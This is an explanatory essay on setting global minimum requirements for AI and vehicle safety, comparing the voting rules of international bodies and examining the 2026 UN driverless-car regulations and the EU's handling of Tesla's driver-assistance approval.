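# Setting a single global floor for AI capability and safety thresholds

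## What a global floor is and which bodies can set one

A global floor for artificial intelligence is a minimum requirement that many countries agree to apply to AI systems or the companies that build them. Countries already share minimum rules for cars and aircraft. For AI, they have only partial measures so far: a United Nations regulation on self-driving cars, some voluntary standards, a reporting scheme, a treaty, and proposals from 2026 about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

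Two rules show how different these minimums can be. The driverless-car regulation, which the UN's vehicle forum approved in June 2026, requires the car to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The manufacturer has to demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The other is a type of rule that AI companies have written into their own safety policies. It requires a developer to add safeguards before releasing a model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon.

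A self-driving car must reach a threshold before anyone may sell it, whereas an AI model takes on new duties once it passes one. A carmaker therefore wants the test to show a lot of ability and has reason to provide good evidence. A model developer is better off, at least in the short run, if the test finds nothing, which is the usual result of a careless test. Courts and insurers have also spent about a century arguing over what a competent driver does, while nobody has comparable experience judging what counts as "real help" in making a weapon.

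### Floors, ceilings and thresholds

A floor leaves countries and companies free to be stricter. A ceiling is a requirement they cannot exceed, either because the law forbids it or because the market makes it impractical. The same agreement can be either one, depending on what it obliges its members to do. Suppose twenty countries agree that all cars must have seat belts, and one of them also demands airbags. The agreement is a floor if that country can turn away cars without airbags, but a ceiling on what it can ask of foreign manufacturers if it has promised to admit any car with seat belts. People use "harmonisation", which means making countries' rules the same or compatible, for both arrangements, and this hides a good deal of disagreement.

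Most floors need a threshold, a stated level that triggers a duty or a ban when crossed, or that a product must reach before its maker may sell it. AI proposals use several kinds of threshold.

- A behaviour threshold concerns how well a system does its job. The competent human driver is one.
- A capability threshold concerns what a model can do if someone asks it to, whether or not anyone has. Real help with a cyberattack is a common example.
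- A risk threshold concerns expected harm, usually likelihood times severity. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that killed 100,000 people, the expected harm would be ten deaths a year, and a regulator could set a limit above or below that.
- A compute threshold concerns the amount of computation that went into training. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

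People care most about risk, but it is the hardest of these to measure, because the one in 10,000 in that example would be somebody's guess. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows the figure before the model is finished. But it tracks danger only loosely, since better methods can produce the same capability with less computation. Capability falls between the two, both in how easy it is to measure and in how closely it tracks danger.

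A floor can be a process requirement, which is a duty to follow a procedure such as an audit or a report. It sets no level, so a company can meet it in full while selling a dangerous product. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is one example. In practice, negotiators combine process requirements with other kinds of floor. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the UN regulation requires good driving, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe), a safety management system, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. The draft of January 2026 also included a risk threshold without a number, requiring freedom from "unreasonable safety risk", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated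 driving systems* (2026).

### Four bodies and their voting rules

People who propose a global floor for AI usually name four existing bodies. WP.29, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva, runs two separate agreements, from 1958 and 1998. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), counted here as one body, share a rulebook and a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies rather than governments themselves. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 194 member states. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.

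These bodies' voting rules differ more than their reputations suggest. The rules for vehicles are in the revised text of the 1958 agreement (United Nations, 2016) and in the *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (United Nations, 1998). ISO/IEC (2026) and ITU (2024) publish their own procedures.

| Body | Who votes | Decision rule | Legal force | Who may go stricter |
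|---|---|---|---|---|
| WP.29, 1958 agreement | Countries that have joined; the EU can cast its members' votes | Four-fifths of those present and voting; the rule then fails if more than one-fifth of parties object within six months | Binds the parties that apply it, and they must accept products that another party has approved under it | Any party may keep its own law, but must still accept those products |
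| WP.29, 1998 agreement | Countries that have joined; the EU can cast its members' votes | Consensus vote: one objection defeats the rule, an abstention does not | A party that votes yes must put the rule through its domestic process, and may still decline it | Any national, regional or local authority |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | Two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to the standard | Anyone |
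| ITU, on policy or regulatory matters | Member states | 70% of replies must support taking a decision; then no state may oppose the text | Voluntary until national law adopts it | Any state |
| OECD | Member states, one vote each | Agreement of all members; an abstention does not block, and the abstaining member stays outside | Decisions normally bind members; recommendations carry political weight only | Any member, for recommendations; for decisions it depends on the wording |

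"Consensus" has different meanings under different rules. Under the 1998 vehicle agreement, it means that nobody present and voting objects. Under the ISO/IEC rulebook, it means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership judges whether that exists. Sustained opposition is, in the rulebook's words, "not akin to a right to veto", so an ISO draft may go to a ballot even if a government believes it has blocked consensus.

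Both systems also require objectors to give reasons. ISO and IEC ignore a negative vote that comes without technical comments. Under the 1998 agreement, an objecting country has sixty days to explain its vote in writing; otherwise the vote counts as a yes.

ITU has two approval procedures, and the choice between them matters about as much as the vote. The one in the table is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. Other technical texts follow a quicker procedure that doesn't require formal consultation of governments. A study group (an ITU expert committee) can move a draft from one procedure to the other if the states and companies at the meeting reach consensus. The first argument over an AI safety text may well be about whether it is "regulatory", because that determines whether a single government can block it.

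Governments fight over these fractions. The 1958 agreement used to require two-thirds, until Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Russia proposed four-fifths in November 2014 and got the change. GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* explains that the EU could reach two-thirds with its own votes. With 27 members, the EU can now carry a new rule alone only if no more than six other countries vote, though it can still block one. Countries outside the EU get another chance to stop a rule during the later objection period. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the driverless-car regulation on 30 July 2026, so they have until the end of January 2027 to object, and the regulation cannot enter into force under the 1958 agreement before then. That agreement has 60 parties according to the United Nations treaty record, so thirteen objections would block the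 regulation.

### What the voting rule does to the level

When a single refusal can block an agreement, the text tends to be no stricter than the most reluctant participant will accept. This is called the lowest common denominator. A reluctant country has this effect only if its vote is needed, which depends on the voting rule.

In a hypothetical negotiation, five states must agree on one rule, whose strictness is measured upward from 0, meaning no rule. Their ideal levels are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Each state votes for any proposal that is at least as close to its ideal as 0 is, so it will accept a rule up to twice as strict as its ideal. The state that wants 2, for example, will accept anything up to 4, because 4 and 0 are equally far from 2.

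| The state's ideal level | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest rule it will vote for | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

If a single vote against can block a rule, the strictest rule that can pass is 4. If four votes out of five are enough, the state that wants 2 can be outvoted, and the strictest rule that can pass is 8.

If the same five states are the only voters, the real procedures give different results even though the states' preferences are unchanged. ISO and IEC require two-thirds of the votes in favour, which here means four, and allow no more than a quarter against. One negative vote is a fifth of the total, so a draft can pass with one state opposed, and the highest floor that can pass is 8. Under ITU's procedure for regulatory texts, a draft at level 5 would have 80% support for taking a decision, above the required 70%, but would fail at the meeting because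 the state that wants 2 opposes it. The highest floor that can pass there is 4.

These are limits, and the level countries adopt depends a lot on who writes the draft. With four votes needed, the state that wants 5 could propose 5 and get it. The example also leaves out bargaining. A reluctant government might accept 6 in exchange for help with testing or access to another country's market. Strictness can also rarely be reduced to one number, because two equally strict states can want different tests.

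At the OECD and under the 1998 vehicle agreement, a state that dislikes a rule can abstain and let the others adopt it, with no duty to apply it itself. If the state that wants 2 abstains, the other four can agree on a floor as high as 8, even under a consensus vote. A state therefore needs its veto only if it wants to stop other countries from adopting the rule, perhaps because its exporters would have to meet it abroad. It is unclear how many states would want this for frontier AI, but there is no reason to assume that none would.

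### Choosing the body

If the same states reach 4 in one body and 8 in another, they will argue about which body to use. Choosing the body most likely to give the result one wants is called forum shopping. Suppose each body in the example adopts the strictest rule it can pass. The states that want 2, 4 and 5 are all closer to 4 than to 8, so they would take the draft to the body where a single objection can block it. The states that want 7 and 9 would prefer the other body.

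The idea has a long history in research on trade. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argued that governments and lobby groups on both sides of a negotiation try to choose whichever set of rules favours the outcome they want. Davis also found that the hardest trade issues end up at the World Trade Organization, because its rules restrict the use of coercion outside it, while countries settle easier issues bilaterally. Parties therefore can't always choose the forum that favours them, and difficult questions may end up in the most formal one.

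*Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch 2007) examines how countries with a complaint about a trading partner's measures choose between filing with the WTO, filing with a regional body, and not filing. Busch argues that they consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as which body would rule most in their favour. Some want a precedent that covers all their trade relations, others want one that covers only a few partners, and some would rather have none. Busch was not writing about standards, but applied to floors, the argument suggests that a strict state might sensibly prefer a level 4 floor across 194 countries to a level 8 floor across thirty if the developers it worries about are outside the thirty.

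Companies can choose the standard that suits them without voting on any. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who described low take-up of the international ones, partly because other documents overlap with them. Industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, and government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, publish guidance and benchmarks that often do the same job as a formal standard, so a developer can follow whichever it prefers. Partly to leave less room for this, Roberts and Ziosi want the traditional standards bodies to write higher-level standards on well-established problems, and newer, faster institutions to write the detailed specifications for advanced models. Their evidence comes from fairness in language models, where people disagree about the goal itself, and they don't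 present it as representative. Testing whether models help with weapons may be an easier case, since hardly any government wants them to, or a harder one, since the tests themselves can be sensitive.

### Why strict states accept low floors and resist low ceilings

Suppose one state wants a floor of 9, another wants 2, and the others offer 4. The strict state can still apply 9 at home, so it gives up very little by agreeing, and it gains slightly because the state that wanted 2 has to come up to 4. It might object that 4 is too weak, but voting no would leave it with less.

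If the same 4 is a ceiling, the obstacle is strict states rather than the lenient states that resist a floor. The strict state would have to admit products that meet only level 4. Without an agreement, it would keep its own law at 9, at least inside its borders, so accepting 4 is a loss and it refuses. A ceiling of 4 doesn't burden the state that wants 2, because it never meant to go that high.

How much a strict state loses under a low global floor depends on whether its own law protects it. Its law mostly protects it from unsafe cars, because the accidents happen on its own roads, but gives it less protection from frontier models. If somebody uses a model from a lenient country to attack a hospital's computers in a strict one, the strict country's rules for its own developers don't help much. The strict state therefore has good reason to care how high the floor for frontier models is, and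 a low floor that is easy to agree on is worth less.

The two vehicle agreements differ on this point. The 1998 text recognises the right of authorities at every level to keep rules "more stringent than those established at the global level", and one of its stated purposes is to avoid lowering protection in member countries. A strict state therefore gives up almost nothing by joining. Under the 1958 agreement, a country that applies a regulation must accept, without further tests, vehicles that another member has approved under it. This duty, called mutual recognition, works as a ceiling on what the country can require of imported cars.

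Strict countries join anyway because they benefit. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that European manufacturers can build to one common set of regulations, knowing that the other members will accept their cars. The agreement also lets a country decline to apply a particular regulation, or stop applying it on a year's notice. For whole vehicles, the regulation can contain several levels of strictness, and a country only has to accept approvals at the highest. Lenient members can use a lower level, and strict members don't have to let in cars that meet only that one. The 1998 agreement likewise allows alternative levels, particularly for developing countries. A floor for AI could also have several levels, since nothing about this approach is specific to cars.

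A low floor can become a ceiling even if no law makes it one. The countries that wrote the 1998 agreement expected that strong global rules would encourage governments to conclude that those rules were enough, which is fine if the rules are strong. Roberts and Ziosi note that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also encourages countries to base their regulations on international standards where these exist. The exceptions are broad and countries diverge in practice, but a government that goes well past the floor may have to justify that to its trading partners and to domestic companies that oppose stricter rules.

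## The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted nearly identical requirements for driverless cars under both of its agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to the 1998 agreement. The two carry very different duties, so comparing them shows fairly clearly how a treaty affects a floor.

Both texts cover automated driving systems, which do all of the driving while they are switched on. UN Regulation 171, by contrast, covers driver assistance, where the human driver stays responsible and has to keep watching the road (text on EUR-Lex). Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, vans, trucks and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that republishes WP.29's papers. WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still work for vehicles without the usual driver controls (UN News,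 *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

### From the vote to the road

Under the 1958 agreement, a regulation that passes the vote and the objection period enters into force for every party that hasn't announced that it disagrees or won't apply it, so it also takes effect for governments that do nothing.

A manufacturer submits its driverless car to the approval authority of any one country that applies Regulation 185. The authority, or a laboratory working for it, checks that the model meets the regulation and that the factory can consistently produce cars that match the model. If the car passes, the authority grants type approval, the government approval a product model needs before it can be sold. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it makes is identical to the approved model. Mutual recognition allows the car to be sold in every other country that applies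 the regulation.

A vote under the 1998 agreement has much less effect. It adds the regulation to a Global Registry, which gives it no legal force in any country. Each party that voted for it must then try to decide quickly whether to adopt it. A country that adopts it notifies the UN within sixty days, and one that rejects it must give reasons. A country that is still undecided after a year only has to send a progress report, then another each year. Parties can also adopt just part of the text, and *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes them as taking "parts or all" of it into national rules.

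The EU already has its own rule for approving fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Once Regulation 185 applies there, the EU can keep that rule, but it must also accept a car that Japan, say, has approved under the UN text. Importers can then avoid any additional EU requirements by using the UN route, so the UN text works much like a ceiling for the EU. China has joined only the 1998 agreement. In January 2026 its representative told WP.29's working party that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China can require every car it imports to meet those provisions, so there the UN text is a floor.

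Countries under the 1958 agreement do have some protection besides the right not to apply a regulation. If one of them finds that approved cars don't meet the regulation, it tells the authority that approved them and may ban their sale until the problem is fixed. The approving country must withdraw the approval if the fix takes longer than three months, or six if no other country objects to an extension.

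This works well for brakes, because anyone can repeat a brake test. With a driverless car, the importing country would often have to show that a foreign authority was wrong to accept an argument about safety, which is harder to prove and more likely to cause offence. The importing country may also lack people who can judge the argument. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also covered authorities that only receive approved cars. The UK replied that they covered only the authorities granting approval.

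### The negotiation

Canada's representative traced the work back a decade, to one WP.29 group on intelligent transport and another on automatic steering. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, also gives a figure of roughly ten years. WP.29 set up GRVA, its working party on automated and connected vehicles, in June 2018. NHTSA says the work on draft regulations took about five years. An informal group under GRVA did most of the writing in the last two years, over eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings, according to the reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

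Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the UK and the United States each supplied a co-chair, and governments did the voting. The group's four secretaries came from organisations close to industry: the American Automotive Policy Council, the Japanese standards body JASIC, the world carmakers' association OICA, and SAE International, which writes engineering standards.

The negotiators decided early on to put the same technical requirements under both agreements. Canada's representative called this a principle of neutrality, and OICA liked it because a carmaker can do its safety work once. The decision also affected the level of the floor, though the session reports don't discuss this. The 1958 agreement needs only four-fifths of the votes, so its members could have outvoted a few reluctant countries and adopted something stricter. But the shared text also had to pass by consensus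 under the other agreement, where China and the United States vote.

GRVA approved the drafts in January 2026 with some wording still in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Some brackets remained in March, and the experts had settled them by the end of May. The items were small. GlobalAutoRegs lists a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in an annex table and a requirement to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The text contains few numbers, and these two were among the last things agreed.

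In May, the experts also noticed that the drafting group had left out material it had already agreed on, and they wrote it back in. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group put the question off until July.

The Global Technical Regulation received twelve votes in favour, from Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States, and none against. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Getting China, Russia and the United States to vote for one safety text in 2026 is an achievement, but it is weaker evidence that the text is demanding, because a yes vote committed each of them only to consider adopting it at home.

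### What a carmaker has to show

Under either text, the manufacturer has to do several different things.

- It must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards from the first design until the last car leaves the road, and have auditors check it.
- It must write a safety case.
- It must show that the simulations it uses for testing are good enough to trust.
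- It must monitor the cars after sale and report on their performance.
- It must fit a recorder that stores safety-relevant data.
- The car must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the wording that Connected Automated Driving quotes from the January draft.

A safety case might claim, for example, that the car gives way to pedestrians at unmarked crossings in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The maker would support this with thousands of simulated crossings, some track tests with dummies, and records from road trials. The claims apply only within the conditions the maker designed the system for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 on judging whether the evidence covers enough. It listed the operating environment, the driving skills involved, types of scenario and compliance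 with traffic rules, and noted that none of these is sufficient alone, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

An assessor then runs some tests of its own. Under another of the Commission's proposals, the assessor can choose scenarios inside the declared conditions, at their edge or outside them, and may use simulation. If the car has crashed during testing, the manufacturer must analyse the cause and, if the system contributed, show what it changed before approval. SAE International proposed requiring this explanation.

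The duties to manage, document, monitor and record are process requirements. Only the driving standard sets a level of performance, so how strict the floor is depends on how an assessor interprets "competent and careful".

### Why the text has few pass marks

Japan's co-chair told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The choice was deliberate but slightly awkward, because under both agreements regulations are supposed to state the test methods that demonstrate compliance.

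Nobody can check a driverless car's crash rate before it goes on sale, although that rate would be an obvious threshold to set. Suppose competent drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million kilometres. A maker would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its system is no worse, because a system with the same rate would have only about a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A hundred test cars each covering 100,000 kilometres a year would take thirty years. Ten thousand cars in ordinary service, each covering 50,000 kilometres a year, would take about seven months, which is a good reason to put so much weight on monitoring after sale.

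The other way to set a pass mark is to specify how the car must behave in particular situations. That is much easier when a rule covers only one kind of driving, and WP.29 had already tried this approach.

### The numerical driver in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, where the car stays in its lane on a motorway-type road and the driver must be ready to take over. It first limited the system to 60 km/h, according to the copy on MarkLines, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must be able to stop itself.

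Many of the rules are numerical. The minimum gap to the car ahead is the speed multiplied by a time that increases with speed. The table on Lexploria gives 1.2 seconds at 20 km/h, for a gap of 6.7 metres, and 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, for a gap of 26.7 metres. The gap may never be less than 2 metres. An inspector can check compliance with a measuring instrument.

Guidance in an annex also contains a numerical model of a competent driver. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk from a sudden hazard and another 0.75 seconds before the brakes come on. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h this driver covers about 19 metres before braking starts and needs another 23 to stop, 42 metres in all. If the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stopped car 50 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it, so the system must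 avoid it too. At 35 metres the model driver hits it, so the collision counts as unpreventable and the system only has to make it less severe.

The approach gives clear answers, but it needs new numbers for each new kind of vehicle. When WP.29 extended the regulation to trucks and buses in 2022, it had to use a separate minimum braking figure of 5 metres per second squared, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records. Braking that hard from 60 km/h takes about 28 metres, compared with 18 at the model driver's peak. A rule for city taxis would also need figures for situations such as children near parked vans, cyclists turning across the car's path, and police officers waving traffic through. For conditions its numbers don't cover, Regulation 157 uses the standard of what a competent and careful human driver could do, which is nearly the phrase that Regulation 185 uses for all driving.

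### Dilution, or the only workable test

The argument that Regulation 185 is a diluted floor starts from the assessor's reliance on a safety case written by the manufacturer. The manufacturer also chooses the conditions the case covers and, to some extent, decides what a competent driver is. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the competent-driver standard, taking account of national differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The UK accepted that some would use a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, and others a list of good driving behaviours. Two cars could pass by different methods and have quite different crash rates.

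Some of the guidance drafted in spring 2026 also loosened expectations for testing. In one proposal on how much testing of the car's fall-back response is sufficient, the Commission removed references to numbers of users and statistical methods for choosing a sample. Another proposal confirmed that test laboratories don't need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for laboratories. In a separate proposal, however, the Commission encouraged makers to submit calculations justifying how many people they tested with. None of this guidance is binding, so its effect in either direction is modest.

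The vagueness matters more under mutual recognition. When another country certifies a following distance of 26.7 metres, the importing country knows exactly what it is accepting. But when the other country certifies that a safety case is convincing, the importing country has to accept that authority's judgement, however strict or lax the authority is. This problem hardly exists under the 1998 agreement, because each country makes its own judgement or adds its own numerical requirements, as China has done.

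Defenders of the text can reasonably reply that more numbers wouldn't necessarily have made it stricter. The model driver in Regulation 157 does nothing until it recognises a danger, then brakes as hard as it can. Good human drivers slow down earlier, because they notice a ball rolling between parked cars or a queue forming ahead. A system that brakes as late and as abruptly as the model would pass, and a manufacturer given a fixed list of scenarios has a strong incentive to optimise for that list. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe autonomy research there, praised the new rules for being neutral about both the technology and its use. A single text covering robotaxis, motorway trucks and shuttle buses probably has to be neutral in this way.

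Some newer cars use one AI model for the whole task, from camera images to steering, so an inspector can't examine a separate part that detects pedestrians. In October 2026, Japan said it is hard to see how such a system makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour, or find the cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Tests written in 2020 for a car's separate parts would not work for these systems. A safety case still requires the maker to explain how it knows the system is safe, but an assessor has to be willing to reject a poor explanation, such as that the car was driven a lot without problems.

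The disagreement depends mainly on that willingness, and nobody has evidence on it yet. The 1958 agreement could provide some, because an approval authority must tell other parties, if they ask, which approvals it has refused or withdrawn, and must share the information behind its decisions. If after several years no authority has ever refused a driverless car, and crash reports differ widely between approved systems, the dilution argument will look strong. A few well-reasoned refusals would count against it.

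On current evidence, it seems right not to make crash-rate targets or long lists of manoeuvres conditions of sale. The loose thresholds for reporting incidents after sale are harder to justify, since that is when the numbers become measurable. The negotiators seem to agree, because they have listed them for further work.

### What the parties left for later

In May, before the vote, the drafting group sorted its unfinished work into four lists. Missing topics included remote assistance, where a person in a control room helps the car, and a common vocabulary for the conditions in which a system may drive. The group also wanted to improve the requirements for the safety case and for monitoring, review the provisions on mutual recognition, and revisit system updates and thresholds. WP.29 extended the group's mandate by three years. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems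 Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

When the group met in Sydney in October 2026, the Commission wanted objective, measurable criteria for the incidents that makers must report, including a threshold for how abruptly a vehicle's speed changes in a crash. It also proposed that countries recognise one another's certificates for safety management systems, and that makers have a recovery plan for a failure across a whole fleet. Mutual recognition would save makers repeated audits, but it would also make each authority's judgement count in other countries.

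The Commission had also looked for measures that give warning before people get hurt. Its researchers tested several on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the car ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Regulators could turn measures like these into thresholds, but tests on human drivers don't show whether the measures predict crashes by automated systems, which may fail in ways people don't.

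Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the car to cancel the handover of control to the user if they still aren't ready when the time allowed runs out, and to bring itself to a safer state, usually a stop. They also warned that readers could take the current wording to mean that the system must switch off whenever the user asks.

The UK submitted a list of defects. The definition of a "critical occurrence", a term that matters for reporting, is logically inconsistent, and the texts never define "area of operation". Some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Drafting faults are normal in a new regulation, but these texts contain few numbers and so rely heavily on their definitions.

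GRVA has set up workshops, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, where authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules. These first met on 15 October. In November, GRVA sent WP.29 a guidance document meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies interpret both texts more consistently (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the guidance succeeds, it will provide some of the consistency that numerical requirements would have, though no authority has to follow it.

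National law has changed less. UN News expected the rules to be in force about a month after the vote, but the objection period is still running, so no country can yet issue an approval under Regulation 185. China said at the June meeting that it was willing to implement the global regulation and keep working on it. On 31 July, the US regulator NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving, with possible chapters on safety management and the safety case. Voluntary guidance wouldn't count as adopting the regulation, because the 1998 agreement defines adoption as putting it into national laws or regulations. The consultation runs until 31 July 2027, five weeks after the first anniversary of the vote, so the first formal US submission to the UN on the regulation may well be a progress report.

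## Tesla's driver assistance and the choice of approving authority

Until the first approvals under Regulation 185, the closest test of how one authority's decision spreads to other countries is a driver-assistance system from the US carmaker Tesla. It spread from the Netherlands to about a dozen EU countries between April and December 2026. Tesla launched it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. The system steers, brakes and accelerates in cities, on country roads and on motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

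Systems like this fall under UN Regulation 171. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, published the original text as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). It required a car to ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or ten if the driver's eyes were on the road. It also prohibited the car from letting the driver set a standing margin above the speed limit. WP.29 has since loosened the rules. The amendments in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) let a system start manoeuvres and skip some hands-on requests, and Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, says that authorities can now approve hands-off driving on motorways. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers manoeuvres that the system starts on other roads. Tesla wanted more than the rules in force allowed, so it needed an exemption.

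### How Article 39 works

The exemption comes from Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the European Union's main law on approving vehicles. It works in steps and covers new technology that conflicts with existing rules.

1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority. It explains which rules its technology conflicts with and supplies test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.
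2. The authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and sends the file to the European Commission and the other member states.
3. Any other state may accept that approval on its own territory by writing to the authority that granted it.
4. The Commission decides whether to authorise the approval for the whole EU, after a committee of member states has voted. A yes needs 55% of the states, which means 15 of the 27, with 65% of the EU's population.
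5. If the Commission authorises the approval, it must also propose changing the UN regulation to fit.

Article 39 postpones mutual recognition until the vote, so a country that doubts the first authority's work can keep the system off its roads until then. If the vote is in favor, the country must allow the system.

It is less clear what happens if the EU does not approve the exemption. In November 2025 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, said that without a majority the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands and other states could still adopt it. But if the Commission formally refuses, Article 39 requires the authority to revoke its approval six months later. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, also reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. The RDW's account is correct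 only if the Commission can fail to get a majority without then issuing a refusal. Cars built before the approval lapsed could still go on sale in the countries that had accepted it, but the law has no rule on whether existing owners would keep a feature they received through a software update.

The last step takes the question back to WP.29, where the EU's 27 votes don't guarantee the four-fifths majority needed for an amendment. The UK and Japan had already said they wanted to pause the work on driver assistance, according to the European Transport Safety Council's letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). If the UN rules don't change, the Commission can extend the Dutch approval after another committee vote, so the EU could keep the system on its roads for years without the UN forum ever agreeing to it. If the rules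 do change, Traficom expects every manufacturer to be able to use the same freedom after about two years.

### How one approval spread

The RDW granted its provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than eighteen months of tests on its own track and on public roads. Lithuania was the first country to recognise it, and Estonia had followed by the end of May (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, 2026). Belgium and Denmark joined on 10 June. By early October, drivers could also use the system in Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Croatia (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). Italy, the largest country so far, followed later in the autumn.

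Regulators elsewhere have relied heavily on the Dutch research, according to *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal. A dozen approvals therefore don't amount to a dozen separate assessments. Denmark's road authority recognised the Dutch approval, although the national motoring association said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour (ETSC, 2026).

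Finland was slower. In June, its regulator, Traficom, viewed the system positively overall and thought it often made safer decisions than a human driver. But Traficom worried about overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, and about drivers having to grab a steering wheel that might already be turning. There was little reason to hurry, since only about 6,500 cars in Finland, 0.24% of the total, could run the system.

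Small countries can spread an approval quickly, but they don't have enough people to win the EU vote. The eight countries that had the system in early October hold about 13% of the EU's population. Adding Italy, Germany and France would bring the total to only eleven countries and roughly 60% of the population, which is still not enough. If Germany and France had both voted no, the other 25 countries would have had about 66%. Sweden and one other country could then have joined Germany and France to block the approval, since a blocking minority needs at least four countries. Tesla therefore had a strong reason to satisfy both Germany and France, whatever it had agreed with the RDW.

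Germany was the first to shift toward approval. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September, and they agreed that the system could drive up to 10% above the speed limit. On 6 October Bilger said Germany would push for fast EU approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). France at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced its own tests in September. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote yes.

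As of 5 December 2026, the member states have not voted. The committee held two meetings without a vote, and the one Finland expected in October slipped to December. The Commission then moved the December meeting from the 1st to the 15th, as The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported.

### The dispute over the safety evidence

The RDW set out its evidence in June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of its own test runs, over 3,000 hours, in conditions including busy city traffic and extreme weather. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas that lacked it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. In April the RDW had called the system safer than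 other driver-assistance systems, but in June it said "at least as safe", a more modest claim that is closer to the legal test.

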